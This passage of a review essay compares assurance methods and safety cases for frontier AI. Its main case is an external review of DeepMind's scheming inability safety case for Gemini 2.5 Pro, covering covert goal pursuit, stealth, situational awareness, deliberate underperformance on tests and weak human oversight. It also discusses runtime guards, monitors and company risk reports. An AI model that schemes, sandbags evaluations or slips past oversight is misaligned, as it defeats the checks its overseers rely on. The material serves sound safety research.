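Here P is confidence in the argument. Suppose the risk of disaster is one in a million if the argument is right and one in a hundred if it is wrong. If P is 99%, the overall risk is about one in 10,000, nearly all of it from the chance that the argument is wrong. But assessors calculate P only after judging the argument sound, so P may not include the chance that they misjudged it.

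### The missing validation

The demand for empirical validation remains unmet. The 2025 report derives its formulas from standard probability theory and applies them to small examples with assumed numbers. It includes no controlled experiment or historical study to show that assessors can supply good inputs and choose the right formula, or that the results lead to better decisions. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge the scepticism that Diemert and colleagues found among practitioners, but say only that they "hope" their simpler calculations will overcome it. In the abstract of a March 2026 revision, they repeat that the method withstands the counterexamples but mention no trial.

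Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026) present a newer rival method in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*. It divides an assessor's opinion of a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. In their usual formula, eight pieces of evidence for a claim and none against it give a belief of 0.8 and an uncertainty of 0.2. With no evidence, uncertainty is 1. The method therefore distinguishes ignorance from evidence against a claim, which a single probability cannot do. But Herd and colleagues illustrate it with a simple example, the same kind of support that Graydon and Holloway had found inadequate ten years earlier.

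## Safety cases for frontier AI

In 2024, safety cases entered the debate about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the time. In *Safety Cases* (2024), Clymer and colleagues proposed that developers use them to justify deploying advanced AI systems, and noted that six British industries already used them. The UK's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, made them a research topic the same year. By October, when Buhl, Sett and colleagues published *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), academics, governments and developers had all shown interest, but it was still unclear what one would look like for frontier AI. Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to safety cases in their safety policies.

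The institute's early work included a template for an inability argument about cyber attacks, which Barrett and colleagues later used to try out the confidence formulas. The institute's researchers wrote the template in CAE and cited Bloomfield and Rushby's "dependability perspective" on AI as background, but did not use Assurance 2.0 as their method. The template is therefore better evidence for the reach of CAE than for that of Assurance 2.0.

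### Assuring the system, not the model

Bloomfield and Rushby made their own proposals at the institute's conference in November 2024. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024), they argue that a model cannot be safe or unsafe by itself, because the hazards lie in the setting where people use it. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aeroplanes, engines and propellers, but it does not certify software separately. Aircraft accidents caused by faulty requirements show why the setting matters. Before the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the designers had not dealt with the failure of a single sensor, which is the kind of mistake that testing a component against its specification would not reveal.

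The developer of a general-purpose model does not know all its eventual uses, so cannot list the hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest working through some representative applications in detail. They found that company and government safety frameworks instead concentrated on worst cases, without explaining how those cases were chosen.

Bloomfield and Rushby's second argument is about testing. The most critical aircraft functions must fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so nobody can establish such a rate by running the system and waiting for failures. Engineers justify their confidence in conventional software largely by understanding how it works. No one understands a large AI model in that way, which leaves random testing, attempts by experts to provoke failures, and other methods that treat it as a black box. They say these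 methods "deliver very low confidence". They also distrust safeguards that work by training the same model further, which they compare to a fox guarding a henhouse.

They would rather put a guard around the AI, a separate component that checks its behaviour while it runs. This helps when checking an answer is easier than producing it. A nuclear reactor's protection system, for instance, can tell whether the plant is within safe limits from a few measurements, such as temperature, pressure and flow, without a detailed model of the core. If engineers can assure the guard to a high standard, they can tolerate much weaker assurance for the component it guards.

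Guards are harder to build for systems that rely more on AI. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that a guard for a self-driving car may itself need AI to perceive the road. For a general assistant that writes software or does research, even specifying a correct result is hard. They recommend several layers of defence and checkers that differ from the main system, but they had conceded in 2024 that it is very difficult to say how much reliability such diversity adds in a particular case. Their approach is therefore most convincing for narrow tasks and least developed for the general-purpose systems that frontier safety cases cover.

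The 2025 paper also calls the alignment of opaque models an "intractable problem" and the focus on existential risk a distraction from nearer harms. It reasons partly from a forecast that artificial general intelligence is remote, and that forecast looks weaker a year later. METR, which evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's latest models in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that they posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automating AI research. The argument for external checks does not depend on the forecast, since people have more reason to want them when models are more capable.

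### The review of DeepMind's safety case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming for Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of its leading models. A model schemes when it covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) used Assurance 2.0 to examine the case. This was a more demanding use of the method than the 2025 trial, which dealt with a fragment of a template.

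Six reviewers each worked about one day a week for three months, or four person-months in total. They first read the case separately and wrote down their doubts, so that they would not influence one another. Later, pairs of reviewers checked the logic and weighed the evidence, and the team wrote three counter-cases. DeepMind clarified its top claim before the project started and could comment on a draft near the end. It does not appear to have published a reply.

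DeepMind's argument has two main premises:

- To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both basic situational awareness, meaning some understanding of itself and its circumstances, and the stealth of the most skilled humans.
- The model lacks at least one of these abilities.

If both premises are true, the model cannot cause severe harm. The reviewers objected that CAE guidance discourages relying on either of two alternatives, and they recommended showing that the model lacks both abilities. That would cover cases in which one ability is enough to cause harm, but not some of the reviewers' own scenarios, in which an employee mistakenly gives a model too much access and the model needs neither ability.

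Those scenarios do not involve scheming, but they fall under DeepMind's top claim, which is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". The reviewers understood that DeepMind had chosen this broad wording deliberately, because it assumed that human oversight would prevent severe harm of any kind.

That assumption also supports the first premise. DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company, so a model under similar oversight would need comparable stealth. DeepMind's diagram lists "threat modelling and examples" as support for this reasoning. Barrett and colleagues found neither a formal threat model nor worked examples, and judged the comparison with employees an intuitive analogy.

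They offered two counterexamples. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, causing an estimated $2 billion or more in losses in the UK alone. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In both cases the usual controls failed to stop an ordinary change to a powerful system, and no one needed exceptional stealth.

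How strong these examples are depends on what counts as severe harm. DeepMind's case did not define it, so the reviewers set their own threshold of losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. The CrowdStrike outage meets this threshold, but Knight Capital lost less than half the required amount. DeepMind has elsewhere described severe harm as harm to humanity, so it might not count either event. If the CrowdStrike outage was severe enough, it refutes the broad claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. But both events were accidents, which makes them weaker evidence about deliberate sabotage. The reviewers' appendix mentions a closer parallel, the Société Générale scandal of 2008, in which a trader concealed positions that cost the bank billions of euros.

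The second premise rests on tests of the model's abilities. The reviewers weighed the results using the idea behind confirmation measures. They found moderate support for narrow claims about how Gemini 2.5 Pro performs on these tests, but only weak support for the claims that matter for deployment, namely that the model lacks the relevant stealth and situational awareness in actual use.

One reason for the difference is that a model can fail a test because it lacks some other skill the task requires. Nine of the 11 tests of situational awareness also followed the same pattern, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests. Of the five tests of stealth, they thought two meaningfully supported DeepMind's claim and two were weak evidence against it. DeepMind had mainly tested the model by itself, but the deployed system the reviewers sketched had 11 components, including the model, memory,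 software tools, monitors and human reviewers.

The reviewers expressed their judgements in words because probabilities would have been highly subjective and the pieces of evidence were not independent. The two people who weighed the evidence found the exercise a useful discipline, but the outputs were "not directly useful". The team did not calculate overall confidence because the argument had unresolved defeaters. This follows Bloomfield and Rushby's order of assessment, but it means the review did not test their formulas.

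### The three counter-cases

The counter-cases do not argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro would cause severe harm, only that DeepMind had not justified its conclusion.

One objection in the counter-case is that a model might deliberately underperform on the tests, a possibility DeepMind had acknowledged but not ruled out. The counter-case also includes Bloomfield and Rushby's argument that black-box testing cannot justify a high-stakes claim by itself. If that is right, better tests would not have been enough, and DeepMind would have needed other kinds of evidence, such as an understanding of how the model works internally or proof that external controls were effective.

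Another problem concerns human oversight. DeepMind had not specified who would review the model's work, how quickly they could intervene or who could shut the model down. The comparison with employees is also doubtful, because an AI system can produce more work than people can check, and many copies of one model can make the same mistake. DeepMind had recognized several of these problems itself.

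Finally, test results describe one version of a model at one time, and developers keep changing their models. The reviewers therefore also wanted evidence about DeepMind as an organisation, including how it controls changes, protects its testing software and ensures that its safety staff are competent, and who could stop a deployment under commercial pressure. Aviation and nuclear power require such evidence alongside product tests.

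### How much weight the review can bear

It was unclear whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment. DeepMind cites it in the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but describes its approach to misalignment as exploratory in its safety framework. Barrett and colleagues judged the case by the standard for a deployment decision. If DeepMind meant it as research, the missing hazard logs and details of internal use are less surprising, but it would still be a mistake to rely on the case for deployment without them.

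Bloomfield is a co-author and helped with both the method and the writing, so the review is not independent uptake of Assurance 2.0. Rushby was not involved. It is also unclear how much the method contributed. The team recorded many of its eventual criticisms during the first, unstructured reading, although the members had studied Assurance 2.0 the week before. DeepMind had already identified ten of the 20 defeaters in the published list. No second team reviewed the same case using another method, so it is impossible to say how many of the other ten an experienced safety engineer would have found without Assurance 2.0.

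### The critique from York

Safety researchers at the University of York reached some of the same conclusions by a different route. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise the work on safety cases by AI companies and the AI Security Institute, including the papers by Clymer, Buhl and their colleagues. Their criticism is not aimed at Assurance 2.0, whose 2025 trial they list among the work that future research could build on.

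Clymer, Buhl and their colleagues justified safety cases partly by their use in industries such as nuclear power. Feakins and colleagues reply that this record is relevant only if AI developers also adopt the practices that accompany safety cases in those industries. Engineers there identify hazards at the start, reduce the risks throughout development and keep the case up to date until the system is retired. The AI literature is mostly about whether a finished model is safe to deploy. Feakins and colleagues argue that an aircraft engine is safe because of the decisions people made while designing and building it, and that a successful test flight is only part of the evidence.

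Bloomfield and Rushby would agree with much of this. Feakins and colleagues also complain that the cyber template supports one claim directly with evidence, without explaining why the evidence is enough. The reviewers of DeepMind's case found the same omission, and Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 has a specific kind of step to prevent it.

Feakins and colleagues disagree with Bloomfield and Rushby about safeguards inside the model. They accept further training as one way to reduce risk, provided that someone examines the remaining risk and takes responsibility for it. They cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research that reduced scheming from over 10% to under 1%. Bloomfield and Rushby would object that this safeguard is part of the component they do not trust, and that the evidence for it comes from black-box tests. York's example argument also treats deceptive AI as a hazard to manage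 now, whereas Bloomfield and Rushby want to focus on more immediate harms. The York argument uses Goal Structuring Notation instead of CAE and does not require deductive steps.

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), by Habli, Hawkins and colleagues at York, had already proposed a broader structure. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. The structure combines four arguments, about ethics, the safety of the whole system, AI models built for a specific purpose, and general-purpose models. In one example, an AI system recommends treatment for sepsis. A doctor worries that it might recommend a drug that raises blood pressure for a patient whose pressure is already high, and this concern becomes a requirement to penalise that behaviour in training.

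This is close to Bloomfield and Rushby's demand to assure the system in its setting. But Habli and colleagues also want the case to show how people have weighed safety against privacy, fairness and human autonomy, which Assurance 2.0 does not require. They acknowledge that there is little robust evidence that safety cases work as a form of regulation. A review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft found that a safety case can become a bureaucratic exercise.

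### Does writing a safety case bias the writer?

In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that AI companies should publish risk reports instead. He thinks people who have to write a case for safety will start looking for reasons to think a model is safe. He expects the effect to be worse because companies want to look good and would probably go ahead even without a convincing case. A risk report would collect the strongest evidence on both sides, including incidents and staff members' views. Greenblatt concedes that a company could also pressure the writers of a risk report.

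Greenblatt discusses a good argument against his own proposal. Evidence about AI risk is often sparse, and companies can avoid looking for it. This lack of evidence counts against deployment if developers must demonstrate safety, but readers of a risk report may find it reassuring. Greenblatt agrees that developers should bear the burden of proof, but he expects them to write bad safety cases and doubts that a bad case would provoke strong action. He would include a safety case in the risk report for others to criticise.

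Feakins and colleagues reply that Greenblatt is describing safety cases done badly, since a good one gathers evidence of risk throughout development. Sam Bowman of Anthropic suggests that the work can also sharpen people's thinking. In the talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, he says that writing about a real model made his team establish which security measures and evidence it actually had. This changed the team's focus "quite dramatically" compared with earlier exercises about hypothetical models. Bowman worked on the case himself, so his assessment is not independent.

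Bloomfield and Rushby share Greenblatt's concern about bias, and their main remedy is defeaters. DeepMind's safety case shows the limits of that remedy. DeepMind recorded ten serious doubts about its own argument but still concluded that the argument would hold for the near future, without explaining why the remaining risks were acceptable. Assurance 2.0 would have required DeepMind to refute each doubt or justify accepting it, but a company that judges its own case can be lenient.

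Outside reviewers are a stronger check because they have no stake in the conclusion. Barrett and colleagues set out to show that the system was unsafe to deploy. They could publish what they liked but saw only public material. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's August 2026 risk report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They had the company's internal version, but Anthropic could veto publication, a power it did not use to remove anything. They agreed that the risk was probably low but called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

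Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also shows that the two formats can overlap, so a document's name does not settle whether its writers are arguing for safety. Its section on misalignment consists largely of eight numbered claims, followed by a list of limitations. The first is an inability claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.

Defeaters and outside review do not address Greenblatt's point that a company might deploy a model anyway. A British nuclear operator must satisfy a regulator that can withhold permission, whereas DeepMind's reviewers could only publish their objections.
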